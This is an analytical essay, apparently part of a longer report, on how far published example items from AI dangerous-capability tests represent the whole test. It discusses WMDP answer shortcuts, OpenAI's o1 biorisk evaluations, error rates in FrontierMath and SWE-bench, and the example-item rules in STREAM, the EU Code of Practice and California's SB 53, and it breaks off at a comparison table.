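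One relevant item doesn't show that the rest are relevant. In another invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, about 30% of a test's questions concern techniques that most misuse would probably not require. A developer that printed one question at random would have a 70% chance of picking one of the others, which would give readers no reason to suspect the problem.

### Answering without the question

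A right answer is evidence of an ability only if a solver needs that ability to reach it. Multiple-choice items often allow shortcuts, such as picking the longest option or the odd one out.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could use shortcuts to answer the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP, a public test of knowledge close to the hazardous kind. They had filtered biology with both peaceful and harmful uses out of their own models' training text, and wanted to know whether those models lacked that knowledge. They gave three other models the answer options without the questions. Random guessing would score 25%, but Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.67%, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%. All three chose the correct option on 405 questions (31.81%).

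If the three models' successes had been independent, they would have had only about 180 correct answers in common. The actual overlap was much larger, which suggests that some questions are easy to guess, though the models may also have learned from similar text. Memorising WMDP itself is unlikely to explain Llama 3.3's score, because its training data reportedly end in December 2023 and WMDP came out in March 2024. O'Brien and colleagues also found that always choosing the longest option would score 46%, well above the 31.2% that Zephyr scored after Li and colleagues removed its hazardous knowledge.

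The shortcuts affected the results that O'Brien and colleagues cared about. Their model trained on unfiltered text scored 52.79% on the full set, but 73.33% on the 405 guessable questions and 43.20% on the other 868. A reader who saw only the overall score would have overestimated how much the model knew.

However, a model that guesses an answer from the options may still be using its knowledge of biology. The strictest filtering of biology from the training data reduced accuracy from 73.33% to 49.14% on the guessable questions and from 43.20% to 34.68% on the others. In both cases, the margin above the 25% expected by chance fell by about half. If the guessable questions required only test-taking tricks, the filtering should have affected them much less.

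*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) found similar evidence in general-knowledge tests. The researchers gave 12 models the answer options without the questions and read a sample of the models' written reasoning. Sometimes the reasoning was shallow, as when a model picked 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the model recalled facts, eliminated false statements or worked out what the missing question must have been. On a school science test, when models guessed the question, their guess matched the real one 83% of the time if they answered correctly and 9% of the time if they didn't. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, but the reasoning in this study passed three standard checks, including whether the models mentioned clues that the researchers had planted.

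*BenchMarker* (2026), which describes a tool for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, gives a procedure for making this distinction. Three strong models see only the options, choose an answer and guess the question. Another model then judges whether the guess means the same as the real question. If the models choose correctly without recovering the question, the item probably has a harmful shortcut. The 405 questions were not separated this way, so it is better to treat them as suspect than as faulty.

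Shortcuts are hard to remove once a test has them. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025) describes a small model trained to choose the correct option without seeing the question. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, a general test with ten options per question, where chance would give 10%. It scored 93% on GoldenSwag, a common-sense test that other researchers had corrected partly to reduce such shortcuts.

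Chandak and colleagues suggest removing the answer options instead. The model answers in its own words, and a second model compares that answer with the correct one. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, this method's agreement with rule-based marking was 0.97 or higher, where 1 is perfect agreement. Multiple-choice scoring of the same problems reached only 0.26, mostly because it gave models credit for problems they couldn't solve without the options.

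### Why one item rarely reveals a shortcut

Some shortcuts are obvious from a single item. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) describes a WMDP cybersecurity question about what a setting called "max_len" does in a software-testing tool. The answer is that it sets a maximum length, so a reader who saw the item would see that a solver could answer it correctly without knowing the tool.

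Most shortcuts are harder to see. O'Brien and colleagues print four of their 405 guessable questions, on subjects such as how an influenza virus copies itself and how the immune system responds to a related strain. They look like reasonable questions for a biology student. In three of the four, the correct option is the longest, but in two of those it is only two characters longer than the next longest.

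Suppose the brewing item offered four explanations for the brewer's reading: the yeast has died, the beer is too cold, the beer has an infection, or the beer has finished fermenting and alcohol has distorted the refractometer reading. A solver could choose the last one just because it is the longest and most specific. But one option has to be the longest, and a reader can't tell from a single item whether the correct option is usually the longest.

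One item is weak evidence of this flaw, as the figures for WMDP show. The longest option is correct in 46% of WMDP's biology questions, compared with about 25% in a test without the flaw. If a reader thought a test was equally likely to be of either kind, seeing one item whose longest option was correct should raise the probability of the flaw from 50% to only about 65%. The reader would need about 37 items to have an 80% chance of detecting the flaw at the usual significance level.

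Even a few dozen items may not be enough to show whether a weaker pattern is real. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations* compares WMDP cybersecurity questions on which an attack on an unlearned model raised the model's accuracy with those on which it did not. The correct option was the longest in 11 of the 21 questions in the first group (52%) and 1 of the 7 in the second (14%). Chance could produce this difference.

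A developer can run the options-only check on the whole test and publish the result without printing another item or helping an attacker. If models score 27% from the options alone on a four-option test, shortcuts are probably not a serious problem. If they score 50%, readers know to discount the headline score.

### OpenAI's tests of o1-preview

In September 2024, OpenAI's *o1 system card* rated its new reasoning model, o1-preview, a medium risk for biological threats. The model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat, but OpenAI concluded that it did not enable non-experts to create one, because that takes "hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace". OpenAI's rules allowed it to release only models rated medium risk or lower after safeguards.

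OpenAI used written tests as an early indicator because it was still developing a laboratory study with Los Alamos National Laboratory. About a month later, Luca Righetti, who went on to co-write the STREAM standard, published a critique of three of these tests, all multiple-choice. His employer, Open Philanthropy, had funded two of the three. Righetti argued that the tests would support OpenAI's conclusion only if they were clearly easier than helping a novice in a laboratory and o1-preview clearly failed them.

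| Test | Task | o1-preview | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA (108 questions) | Find and fix mistakes in laboratory protocols | 74.5%; 81% for the final model | About 79%, with internet access |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Recall practical details that people rarely write down | 69.1% | Not reported at the time |
| Cloning Scenarios (33 questions) | Predict the results of multi-step experiments with DNA | 39.4% | About 60% |

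Righetti accepted that ProtocolQA was probably easier than real laboratory work, so a clear failure by o1-preview would have been good evidence for OpenAI's conclusion. But the model did about as well as the experts. OpenAI didn't report the experts' score, which Righetti took from FutureHouse, the test's maker.

The tacit knowledge test came from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific and had more to do with biological weapons. OpenAI wrote that o1-preview had "non-trivially" outperformed GPT-4o, but the difference was only 2.4 percentage points. More importantly, readers had no expert score to compare with the 69.1%. Righetti thought that score might already match expert performance.

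On Cloning Scenarios, o1-preview clearly did worse than experts. But FutureHouse had designed these questions to be difficult for professional biologists, who typically needed 10 to 60 minutes and specialised software for each one. A novice might need help with something much simpler, and some weapons require no cloning. The model also lacked the software, though this may not have mattered much, since the US AI Safety Institute later found that giving models such tools had "no clear effect" on their cloning scores.

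Righetti was also suspicious because four of the five models scored exactly 39.4% on this test. He assumed it had 41 questions, but OpenAI's card gives 33. With 33 questions, 39.4% is 13 correct answers and each extra correct answer adds three points, so ties are less surprising.

He also pointed out that a model and a novice might do better together than either alone. In an earlier OpenAI test with longer biology questions, novices scored 20–30% with the internet and 50–70% when they also had GPT-4o, although GPT-4o by itself later scored around zero. The figures come from separate reports, and OpenAI may have changed the questions or scoring in between.

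In its section on biological threats, OpenAI printed no item from any of the three tests. Its one example came from a different test, in which a model had to find a virus's genome in a public database and copy out the first 60 letters. Examples from the three tests, especially from Gryphon's private questions, would have helped readers judge whether the tests were easier than laboratory work. But no example could have shown that o1-preview matched the experts on ProtocolQA, because readers needed the human score for that.

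Readers of the critique disagreed about what the tests measured. One argued that cloning isn't very hard and that most of the troubleshooting advice is already on YouTube, though beginners would find the work slow and error-prone. If so, OpenAI overestimated the barrier that o1-preview supposedly couldn't help with. Others debated whether the mismatch between ProtocolQA and BioLP-bench scores was a reason to distrust such tests.

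### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI answered several of these objections in its December 2024 card for the full o1 model (OpenAI, 2024). It turned the 108 ProtocolQA questions into open-ended ones and gave them to 19 scientists with doctorates. All the models scored below the median expert (42%) and well below the expert consensus (57%). These results are better evidence for OpenAI's conclusion than those from the multiple-choice version, on which o1-preview had matched the experts.

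In the new expert results on Gryphon's test, however, the median expert scored 57% and the consensus 80%. Every model, including the older GPT-4o, did better than the median expert, so Righetti's suspicion was largely right.

OpenAI also dropped Cloning Scenarios and added BioLP-bench, on which o1-preview scored 36%, just below the published expert average of 38.4%. This was hardly the clear failure Righetti had asked for, yet OpenAI repeated its September conclusion about non-experts word for word. The database task was still the only example in the section on chemical and biological threats.

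According to O'Brien and colleagues, in 2025 OpenAI took the precaution of treating ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer, as having high biological and chemical capability. It no longer relied on showing that the model lacked that capability.

### Connecting written answers to laboratory work

Improving written tests can narrow the gap between test results and practical performance, but only physical work can show how large that gap is. It may be wide, since novices with AI models in the trial by Hong and colleagues did no better on the core laboratory sequence than those without.

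SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* suggests using trials in which people do laboratory work with a model's help to find out which written tests are informative. If a model did not help participants avoid a common mistake in a laboratory method, researchers could check whether it also fails written questions about that method. They could then give a newer model the same questions and compare the results. If differences in written scores reliably matched differences in laboratory success, developers could use the written test to estimate the effect of each new model. A trial can cost millions of dollars, whereas developing a written test costs tens or hundreds of thousands.

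An example would be much more informative if a study had compared models' scores on similar items with how well the models help novices. The developer could then print the item and report, for instance, that novices tend to get stuck at the step it covers when they use models that fail similar items. Without such a study, readers can only guess from the item's subject how the two are related.

### Why claims of inability need better items

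A developer that says its model lacks a dangerous ability needs stronger evidence from its tests than one that takes precautions because it can't rule the ability out. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) notes that safety arguments often assume that a model which doesn't show an ability in tests probably can't use it to cause harm. How reliable that assumption is depends on the quality of the test items.

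To support a claim of inability, test items have to be hard enough for the model to fail, but no harder than the help an attacker would need. They also have to be close enough to the threat that failing them would matter. A model that fails to calculate the sugar content of an unusual Belgian syrup might still be able to help a beginner with a stuck fermentation. Failing to explain a false refractometer reading is better evidence of inability, because a beginner may well need that explanation.

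Readers should look for reasons other than a lack of ability that the model might have failed the printed item. It may have lacked software that an attacker would have, refused to answer, or faced a question that experts also get wrong. The developer may not have tried hard enough to get the model's best performance. SecureBio warns that scores are usually lower bounds on ability, because a determined user with time and resources can often get better performance from a model than a standard test does.

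Shortcuts, such as answers that can be guessed, raise scores by contrast. They strengthen the case for inability if a model fails anyway, but may lead the developer to overestimate the danger if it passes.

A precautionary finding requires much less evidence, because the developer only has to say that its tests no longer provide enough reassurance. Epoch AI concludes that existing biological evaluations are not strong evidence that models enable amateurs to develop weapons, but that Anthropic was still largely justified in adopting stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4. Claiming that a model definitely enables amateurs would take far better evidence than the precaution required or the tests provide. Righetti wrote in an earlier essay, *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, that a model is probably safe if it fails such tests, but that passing them doesn't clearly show it is dangerous.

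SecureBio argues that wrongly ruling out a biological risk does far more harm than a false alarm. Suppose, purely for illustration, that it does 100 times as much. Precautions would then be worthwhile whenever the chance that the model has the ability is above about 1%. A developer could reasonably take them after weak tests with unconvincing examples, although needless safeguards would still inconvenience legitimate researchers. To justify skipping them, the developer would have to show that the chance was below about 1%, and one published example of the model failing would be very little evidence of that.

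## How often published examples mislead

An example misleads when it gives a competent reader a wrong belief about the test set's difficulty, content or quality. For instance, a virology question misleads a virologist who understands it but concludes that the whole test covers virology, when most of it covers chemistry. The question is not misleading just because someone who knows no biology misunderstands it.

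To measure how often published examples mislead, researchers would need a collection of them and access to the test sets behind them. They could show each example to experts, ask what share of the test a typical specialist would get right, and count the estimates that were off by more than 20 percentage points. Developers of dangerous-capability tests are unlikely to share their items for this, but researchers could run the same study on public test sets by showing each expert only one item.

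McCaslin and colleagues warn about unrepresentative examples but don't estimate how common they are. Reed and colleagues found no example questions in the three model reports they examined, so we can't calculate a rate from those reports either. Any estimate therefore has to be indirect, starting with how authors choose their examples and how much a test's items differ from each other.

### Why authors don't choose at random

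Authors have good reasons for choosing the examples they publish. A clear example is easy to explain, a hard one makes the test look demanding, and a safe one is more likely to pass a security review. Each of these choices misleads readers in a different way.

The brewing item is clear because it has a single mistake and a numerical answer. If most of the other items in its test asked whether a recipe would taste "balanced", readers who saw only the brewing item would think the scoring was much more objective than it is. An author looking for a clear item may also prefer one that reviewers have checked carefully, in which case the printed item will probably contain fewer errors than the rest.

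Publishing a hard item as an example can make a test look harder than it is, even if the author chose from only a few items. Suppose the success rates for a test's items are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, so the average is 50%. If an author looks at five random items and prints the hardest, its success rate will be about 17% on average.

An unusually hard example makes a model that passed the test look more capable than it is. An unusually easy example is more worrying in a report that claims a model is safe, because readers will conclude that the model couldn't do basic tasks when it failed on much harder ones.

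A similar problem arises when a developer shortens a test. McCaslin and colleagues note that keeping unusually difficult items can set too high a standard for the model, and they want developers to explain how they chose the items.

An example task chosen because it is safe may not represent the test's threat relevance. The Frontier Model Forum wants public example tasks to be low-risk, while McCaslin and colleagues want developers to say whether an example is representative in this respect. If the rest of the test is more dangerous, a developer can satisfy both only by saying that the example is unrepresentative.

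Suppose experts rate the threat relevance of each item from 1 to 5, the test averages 3.5, and security reviewers clear only items rated 1 or 2 for publication. Every published example will be at least 1.5 points below the average. Choosing at random from the cleared items doesn't correct this, because the reviewers have already removed every item rated above 2.

Readers who see only a harmless example may dismiss the test whatever the result. They may take a high score as skill at trivia and a low score as weak evidence that the model is safe. A report could prevent this with one sentence, such as "We chose this item because it is safe to print, and most of the others are closer to a real attack."

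Alternatively, the developer could draw an item at random and then sanitize it. Redaction would still hide much of the item's relevance, but the developer would not have chosen the item for being harmless. If the item was too dangerous to publish even after redaction, the developer could draw another and report how many it had rejected. If it had rejected six, for example, readers would know that the published item was probably less dangerous than most of the test.

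### What a few random items can reveal

Random items do allow some firm conclusions about a test's quality. If a share *f* of the items in a large test are flawed and a developer prints *k* of them at random, the chance that at least one printed item is flawed is:

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

If 30% of the items are flawed, a single example shows a flaw 30% of the time, and a set of five includes at least one flawed item 83% of the time. If 10% are flawed, a set of five includes at least one only 41% of the time.

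A reader usually has to judge the test from its printed examples. Suppose five items are printed, chosen at random, and all are sound. If 45% of the test were flawed, this would still happen about 5% of the time. At the usual 95% confidence level, the reader can therefore rule out only flaw rates above about 45%.

Examples from a small test put slightly tighter limits on the share of flawed items, because each example is a larger part of the test. If five examples from a 48-item test are sound, the test could still contain 20 flawed items at the 95% confidence level. To show with the same confidence that fewer than a tenth of the items were flawed, the developer would have to publish 21 sound ones, which would disclose nearly half the test.

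Random examples can be more useful for judging a test's difficulty. If the items' success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, a single random item will be more than 25 points from the average half of the time. It would therefore often mislead a reader who assumed that the whole test was like it. The average of five random items would be that far off only about 5% of the time, but readers would need the items' measured success rates to calculate that average.

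These calculations don't hold for items that an author picked by hand. The author may have checked a dozen and printed the five that looked best. In that case, the rest of the test could have almost any flaw rate, even if all five examples are sound.

Readers may not be able to tell how examples were selected. In *FrontierMath*, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) announced a set of very difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. They released five problems with solutions and called them "representative", but the announcement doesn't explain how they chose them. A representative sample could be a random draw, a balanced mixture of subjects, or a set that looked typical to them. The arithmetic above applies only to a random draw.

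### Errors that reviewers missed

The calculations also assume that a reader who sees a flawed item will notice the flaw. FrontierMath suggests that this can be very optimistic.

The problems are original, and their answers are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects that a computer can check. Expert mathematicians reviewed each problem for correctness and ambiguity. Besiroglu and colleagues then had a random subsample reviewed again, and the reviewers found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. The team considered this comparable to the error rates in other major test sets, and said it was expanding the review process to reduce errors.

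In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid and planned a thorough human review. It released a corrected version on 12 June. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 and removed 12.

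The errors were about as common in the top tier, which holds the hardest problems, as in the rest of the set. They affected 19 of the 50 top-tier problems (38%) and 128 of the other 300 (43%). But Epoch AI removed 7 top-tier problems and only 5 of the others, so a flawed problem in the top tier was much less likely to be corrected and kept.

Chance in drawing the 2024 subsample is unlikely to explain the jump from 5% to 42%. Even if the second reviewers had examined only 20 problems and found one error, the 95% confidence interval would reach only about 25%. The problem set had changed by 2026, and Epoch AI may have counted smaller errors that year. But the second reviewers probably also missed many errors, since a typical problem takes a specialist hours or days to solve and a reviewer can't easily redo that work.

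If the 2024 reviewers had faced the same 42% flaw rate and caught errors in 5% of problems, they would have been detecting about 12% of the flawed ones. To allow for this, the formula needs the chance *d* that a reader notices a flaw:

1 − (1 − *fd*)ᵏ

Five problems chosen at random from a set in which 42% are flawed would include at least one flawed problem 93% of the time. Readers as good as those reviewers would notice a flaw only 23% of the time. Readers of a redacted item would probably notice flaws even less often.

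### A public problem with a mistake in it

Epoch AI keeps all but 12 FrontierMath problems private, and at least one of those 12 contained an error. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists a correction to the wording of a problem called PLD1 in its changelog entry for 23 January 2026. The problem belongs to a public set dated 28 February 2025, so the error seems to have been public for almost 11 months.

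Several models had given the right answer to the problem as printed. Epoch AI presumably had a different answer in its key, because it said it had not updated the models' scores on the public set, which was "just for illustrative purposes". This did not affect the headline results, which come from the private problems. But Epoch AI recommends the records of models' attempts at the public problems as the best way to understand how it runs the test. A reader who looked up PLD1 in those records before the correction could have seen capable models apparently failing it and concluded that it was extremely hard.

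The same confusion can affect a whole score. Before the June corrections, Gemini 3 Pro scored 38% on the private problems outside the top tier. Only about 57% of the problems in those tiers needed no correction. If the model earned no points on the flawed problems, it solved about two-thirds of the sound ones, and the test was much easier for it than 38% suggests. The share of sound problems it solved is probably lower, because some of the errors may not have changed the answer.

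### When the hardest items are broken

Errors in programming tests show why a hard-looking example may be a particularly bad guide. SWE-bench Verified is a public set of 500 tasks from real software projects. Each task describes a fault that the model has to correct by changing the code. Tests that the model can't see then check the result, so the description is only part of the task.

In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 candidate tasks for SWE-bench Verified to remove bad ones. Three engineers reviewed each task independently, and the 500 that passed became the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a further audit of 138 of the 500, in which at least six engineers examined each task. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of the 82, the hidden tests accepted only one particular way of writing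 the solution. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the task description hadn't requested.

One task is to change a program that draws diagrams of other programs' structure. The description is short and includes an example of the desired output. But the hidden tests require a function with a specific name that isn't in the description, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. A programmer who read only the description would think the task was modest and well defined, and wouldn't know that it was almost impossible to pass.

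OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts, so the 59.4% share of flawed tasks among them can't be applied to all 500. The 82 flawed tasks alone still make up 16% of the full set.

However, the biased sample is the relevant one for choosing an example, because an author who wants to show how demanding a test is will look for a task that models keep failing. In SWE-bench Verified, more than half of such tasks were broken. OpenAI describes the flawed tasks as extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person, so a broken task is easily mistaken for an advanced one.

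An impressive success can similarly mislead when the model relies on memorized information. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as nearly impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting that the task description didn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model mentioned the software version that introduced the setting, apparently recalling it from release notes in its training data. If a model report had printed this task as an example of what GPT-5.2 could do, readers would have taken it as evidence of programming skill, without knowing that the model may have remembered the setting.

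OpenAI recommended another set, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement in February 2026 but withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two reviews of 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged. In the first, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken. In the second, five software engineers reviewed each task and judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of all the tasks in the set are broken. Neither review covered the tasks that the filter had passed, so there may be more broken tasks.

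| Test set | Access | What reviewers examined closely | Flaws found |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Private, apart from 12 problems | The whole set, with AI assistance | 42% of 350 problems |
| SWE-bench Pro | Public (the 731 tasks that match OpenAI's percentages) | 286 tasks flagged by an automated filter | 27.4% or 34.1% of 731 tasks, depending on the review |
| SWE-bench Verified | Public | 138 tasks that o3 often failed | 59.4% of the 138, or at least 16% of all 500 |

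Flaws can make a test easier as well as harder. Some SWE-bench Pro tasks have tests that reject correct solutions, while others have tests so weak that an incomplete solution passes. The best pass rate on the set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved only the sound ones would score 70%, so the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks through weak tests, lucky guesses or memory.

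None of the three benchmarks tests knowledge of biological or chemical weapons, so their flaw rates can't be assumed to apply to tests that do. The problems in the two programming sets come largely from reusing tests that developers had written for another purpose, a weakness that virology questions written by experts don't have. FrontierMath is a closer comparison, because experts wrote its problems for the benchmark and most outsiders can't see them. But its answers are objectively right or wrong, which is often not true of advice about a laboratory procedure.

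Public access didn't prevent the flaws, either. SWE-bench Verified had been available since August 2024 and was widely used by developers, but OpenAI didn't publish its audit until 18 months later. If so many flaws could remain in a complete public set, a reader is unlikely to detect a similar problem from one item in a model report. The owner of a private set is much better placed to look for flaws. OpenAI argues that current AI models have made such checks cheaper and more thorough, and a developer could run them on its whole test and report the flaw rate without publishing anything else.

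### The medallists' remarks on FrontierMath

Experts' remarks about secret test items can mislead just as hand-picked examples can. Besiroglu and colleagues quoted two winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, who had reviewed some of FrontierMath's "research-level problems". Terence Tao called them "extremely challenging". Timothy Gowers wrote that he had no idea how to solve the ones he had looked at, and that they seemed at a different level from problems in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students.

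Both remarks described only the problems the two men had seen. The announcement made this clear, but it also called the whole set "expert-level" without mentioning that some problems were much less advanced. Epoch AI now says the first three of FrontierMath's four tiers range from undergraduate problems to ones suitable for an advanced graduate student. Scientific American gives a similar range but calls the third tier research-level.

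Scientific American reported that, by April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini could solve around 20% of the questions. If at least a fifth of the set was at undergraduate level, the model could have reached that score without solving any research-level problems. But a reader could easily have taken the medallists to be describing a typical problem, and concluded that o4-mini could solve a fifth of the problems that had baffled Gowers.

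Later results show how much the choice of tier matters. Epoch AI reports that, on the version of FrontierMath before the June corrections, Gemini 3 Pro scored 38% on the first three tiers, which make up most of the set, and 19% on the fourth. Someone who judged all of FrontierMath by the fourth tier would have expected about half the score the model got on the first three.

Epoch AI also now reserves the label "research-level" for the fourth tier, which it added in 2025, after the medallists made their remarks. A reader who comes across the quotations today might well think they refer to problems that neither man had seen.

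It is unclear whether this misled readers. Epoch AI quoted the medallists accurately and identified the problems they had reviewed. Its statement that problems typically take specialists hours or days could also be true of an undergraduate problem, since a problem can require only basic theory and still take hours. Gowers also said that the problems were "not really in my area", which would suggest to a careful reader that some of the difficulty came from unfamiliar subject matter.

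The announcement could have stated how many problems were in each tier and how many from each tier the medallists had seen. This would have removed most of the ambiguity without revealing anything about the problems themselves.

### How much one example is worth

Reed and colleagues argue that publishing even a single item from a private test gives outsiders valuable insight into it while preserving many of the benefits of keeping it private. They also argue that developers can generally redact a dangerous example without losing what readers need. They base both claims on their comparison of model reports, not on an experiment with readers.

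The claim about privacy is easy to accept, because publishing an example exposes only that item. Whether the claim about insight holds depends on what the reader wants to know. If every item in a test has the same answer format and scoring rule, one complete example shows both, however it was chosen. Difficulty and threat relevance usually vary from item to item, so one example can't show the average or the range. One example is also almost useless for estimating the share of flawed items, because the estimate could only be 0% or 100%.

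Reed and colleagues make their strongest case with Anthropic's 33 questions about biological weapons, where readers couldn't tell whether the questions asked for facts or for plans. If all 33 have the same form, one redacted question would show readers which form it is. But if, say, 20 ask for facts and 13 ask for plans, a random example would be a factual question 61% of the time. Readers who saw a factual question would have no reason to suspect that others asked for plans, so they would go from knowing they were unsure to being wrong without realizing it.

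Anthropic could avoid this by printing one question of each kind and saying how many of each there are. That would use up 2 of the 33 questions instead of 1. If it would print only one, giving both counts beside it would still prevent the mistake.

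## What reporting standards ask for and what reports contain

Two voluntary standards ask AI developers to publish an example from each test of dangerous knowledge. The European Union's code of practice requires examples, but developers send them to a regulator instead of publishing them. California's law doesn't require any, although it regulates how developers redact what they publish.

### The Frontier Model Forum's tiers

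The Frontier Model Forum sorts information from biological safety tests into three tiers by who should see it. Tier 1 is for the public. Tier 2 is for trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers, other AI developers and key vendors. Tier 3 is for the few parties responsible for guarding against the risk, usually the developer and sometimes a government agency.

The redacted example question belongs in Tier 1, as part of a report's general account of its methods. Example tasks also belong in Tier 1, unless they specify hazardous information, which puts them in Tier 2 or 3. A developer could therefore publish a question with the virus's name blacked out and show the complete question to a government laboratory.

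These are recommendations, and the tier for example tasks can change with the test result. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some experts want more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, partly so that outsiders can check the claim. If the model has crossed a danger threshold, researchers may publish little more than the overall level of risk.

This is sensible for details of what a dangerous model can do, but less so for the test questions, which contain the same information whether the model passes or fails. Knowing that a model passed a particular question could show an attacker where the model would be useful, but a developer can publish the question without the model's result. If developers withheld examples whenever a model crossed a threshold, readers would see the fewest examples for the models that worried them most.

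### STREAM's criterion

McCaslin and colleagues set two levels of compliance for example items. At minimum, a report must give one test item and a sample answer for each evaluation, with redactions if necessary. For full credit, it must also state whether the item is representative of the test in difficulty and threat relevance, and explain any way in which it isn't. A grader awards one point for full compliance, half a point for the minimum and nothing otherwise. A report can earn the full point with an item much easier than most in the test, as long as it discloses this.

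The model report itself has to include the example, even when anyone can download the test questions, as with WMDP. McCaslin and colleagues want readers to have all the evidence in one place, and developers also change public tests before using them. For instance, OpenAI made ProtocolQA open-ended, so an item copied from the original would have shown readers answer options that the models never saw.

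The criterion doesn't ask how the developer chose the item, although STREAM does ask how the developer chose which items to keep in a shortened test. A developer could satisfy the criterion by printing its clearest question and calling it typical. Adding "we drew this item at random" would give readers a much better reason to believe that the item is typical.

It is also unclear whose answer the report should print. BAM-23, the invented specimen, comes with a "high-scoring" answer, which shows what success looks like. The model's own answer, which might be wrong, would show what the model did. For the brewing item, a correct answer explains how alcohol distorts the refractometer reading, and a wrong answer from the model might show that it used the reading without correcting for alcohol. Both answers would be useful, and adding the model's would take the developer almost no effort because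 it already has the transcript.

The example is only one of 28 criteria, so a report can leave it out and still score well. The current version of STREAM also covers only question-and-answer tests and similar benchmarks in chemistry and biology. McCaslin and colleagues don't consider it sufficient for trials that measure how much a model helps people, or for red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour.

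### Random samples for the EU's AI Office

The EU's rules are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary Code of Practice that developers can sign as a way of complying with the EU AI Act. The chapter covers the most advanced general-purpose models, and the independent experts who led the drafting assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under it. Signatories must send a model report for each such model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models.

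Measure 7.3 requires this report to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. An output could be a short answer or the record of a long task. The developer also has to include any particular record that materially affects the understanding of a risk. The AI Office can ask for a larger random sample.

Random selection prevents a developer from choosing a flattering item, and real outputs show what the model did. But inputs and outputs don't include the answer key. If officials received the brewing item and a model's reply that the beer had finished at 1.012, they would have to work out themselves whether the reply was right. Measure 7.3 separately requires a description of how the developer scored its tests, but that description may not give the correct answer to each sampled item.

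The five samples can also come from fewer than five questions, because developers often run a model several times on each question. If a model has answered each of 33 questions many times, five random records will include at least two from the same question about 27% of the time. Even if all five items are different and sound, almost half of a large test could still be flawed, so the AI Office's right to ask for more is important.

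Under Measure 7.7, the AI Office gets the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. The developer normally has to provide it by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late, as long as the developer sends an interim report. The interim report has to justify the decision to release the model but doesn't have to include the samples, so the AI Office might not see any until three weeks after the release.

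The public is entitled to much less. Measure 10.2 requires developers to publish a summary of the model report only if this is necessary to assess or reduce a large-scale risk. They can remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The summary has to describe the risk assessment's results at a high level, but it doesn't have to include test items.

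Readers outside the AI Office therefore depend on its staff to examine the samples. In a statement published with the chapter, the experts who led the drafting urged the European Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people, and wrote that its staff constantly faced urgent deadlines. The staff would also need a virologist to judge a virology item. Neither measure requires the AI Office to publish its opinion of the items it receives, so a reader of the public summary may never learn whether anyone found them too easy.

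### California's redaction rule

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and imposes extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. When one of these larger developers releases a new model, it must publish, in a system card or elsewhere, summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), notes that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures.

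The law allows redactions that are necessary to protect the developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. A developer that redacts information must "describe the character and justification of the redaction" in the published document, as far as the reasons for the redaction permit, and must keep the unredacted information for five years.

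BAM-23 would meet about half of this rule. Labels such as "pathogen" and "protocol steps" describe what kind of content is missing, but the specimen doesn't explain why each part was removed. One added sentence would fix that: "We removed the pathogen and the protocol because together they would help someone make the pathogen more dangerous."

However, the rule may do little to encourage developers to publish examples. A developer that prints a redacted item in its system card probably has to explain the redactions, but the law requires only summaries, so a developer can avoid this by describing the test in a sentence and printing no item.

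The five-year requirement could still help if an investigator later doubts a developer's reasons. In the botulinum case, the health department gave the media a false reason for withholding the toxin's sequence. California law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. Calling an unusually easy item "typical" might break this rule if the developer knew it wasn't and the item mattered to its safety claim, but a careless choice probably wouldn't.

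An earlier version of the bill required independent audits from 2030. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators removed this requirement in response to opposition. Auditors might have been able to compare the examples printed in reports with the actual tests.

The table compares the rules.

| Rule | Example required | Who sees it | Redaction | Is it representative? |
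|---|---|---|---|---|
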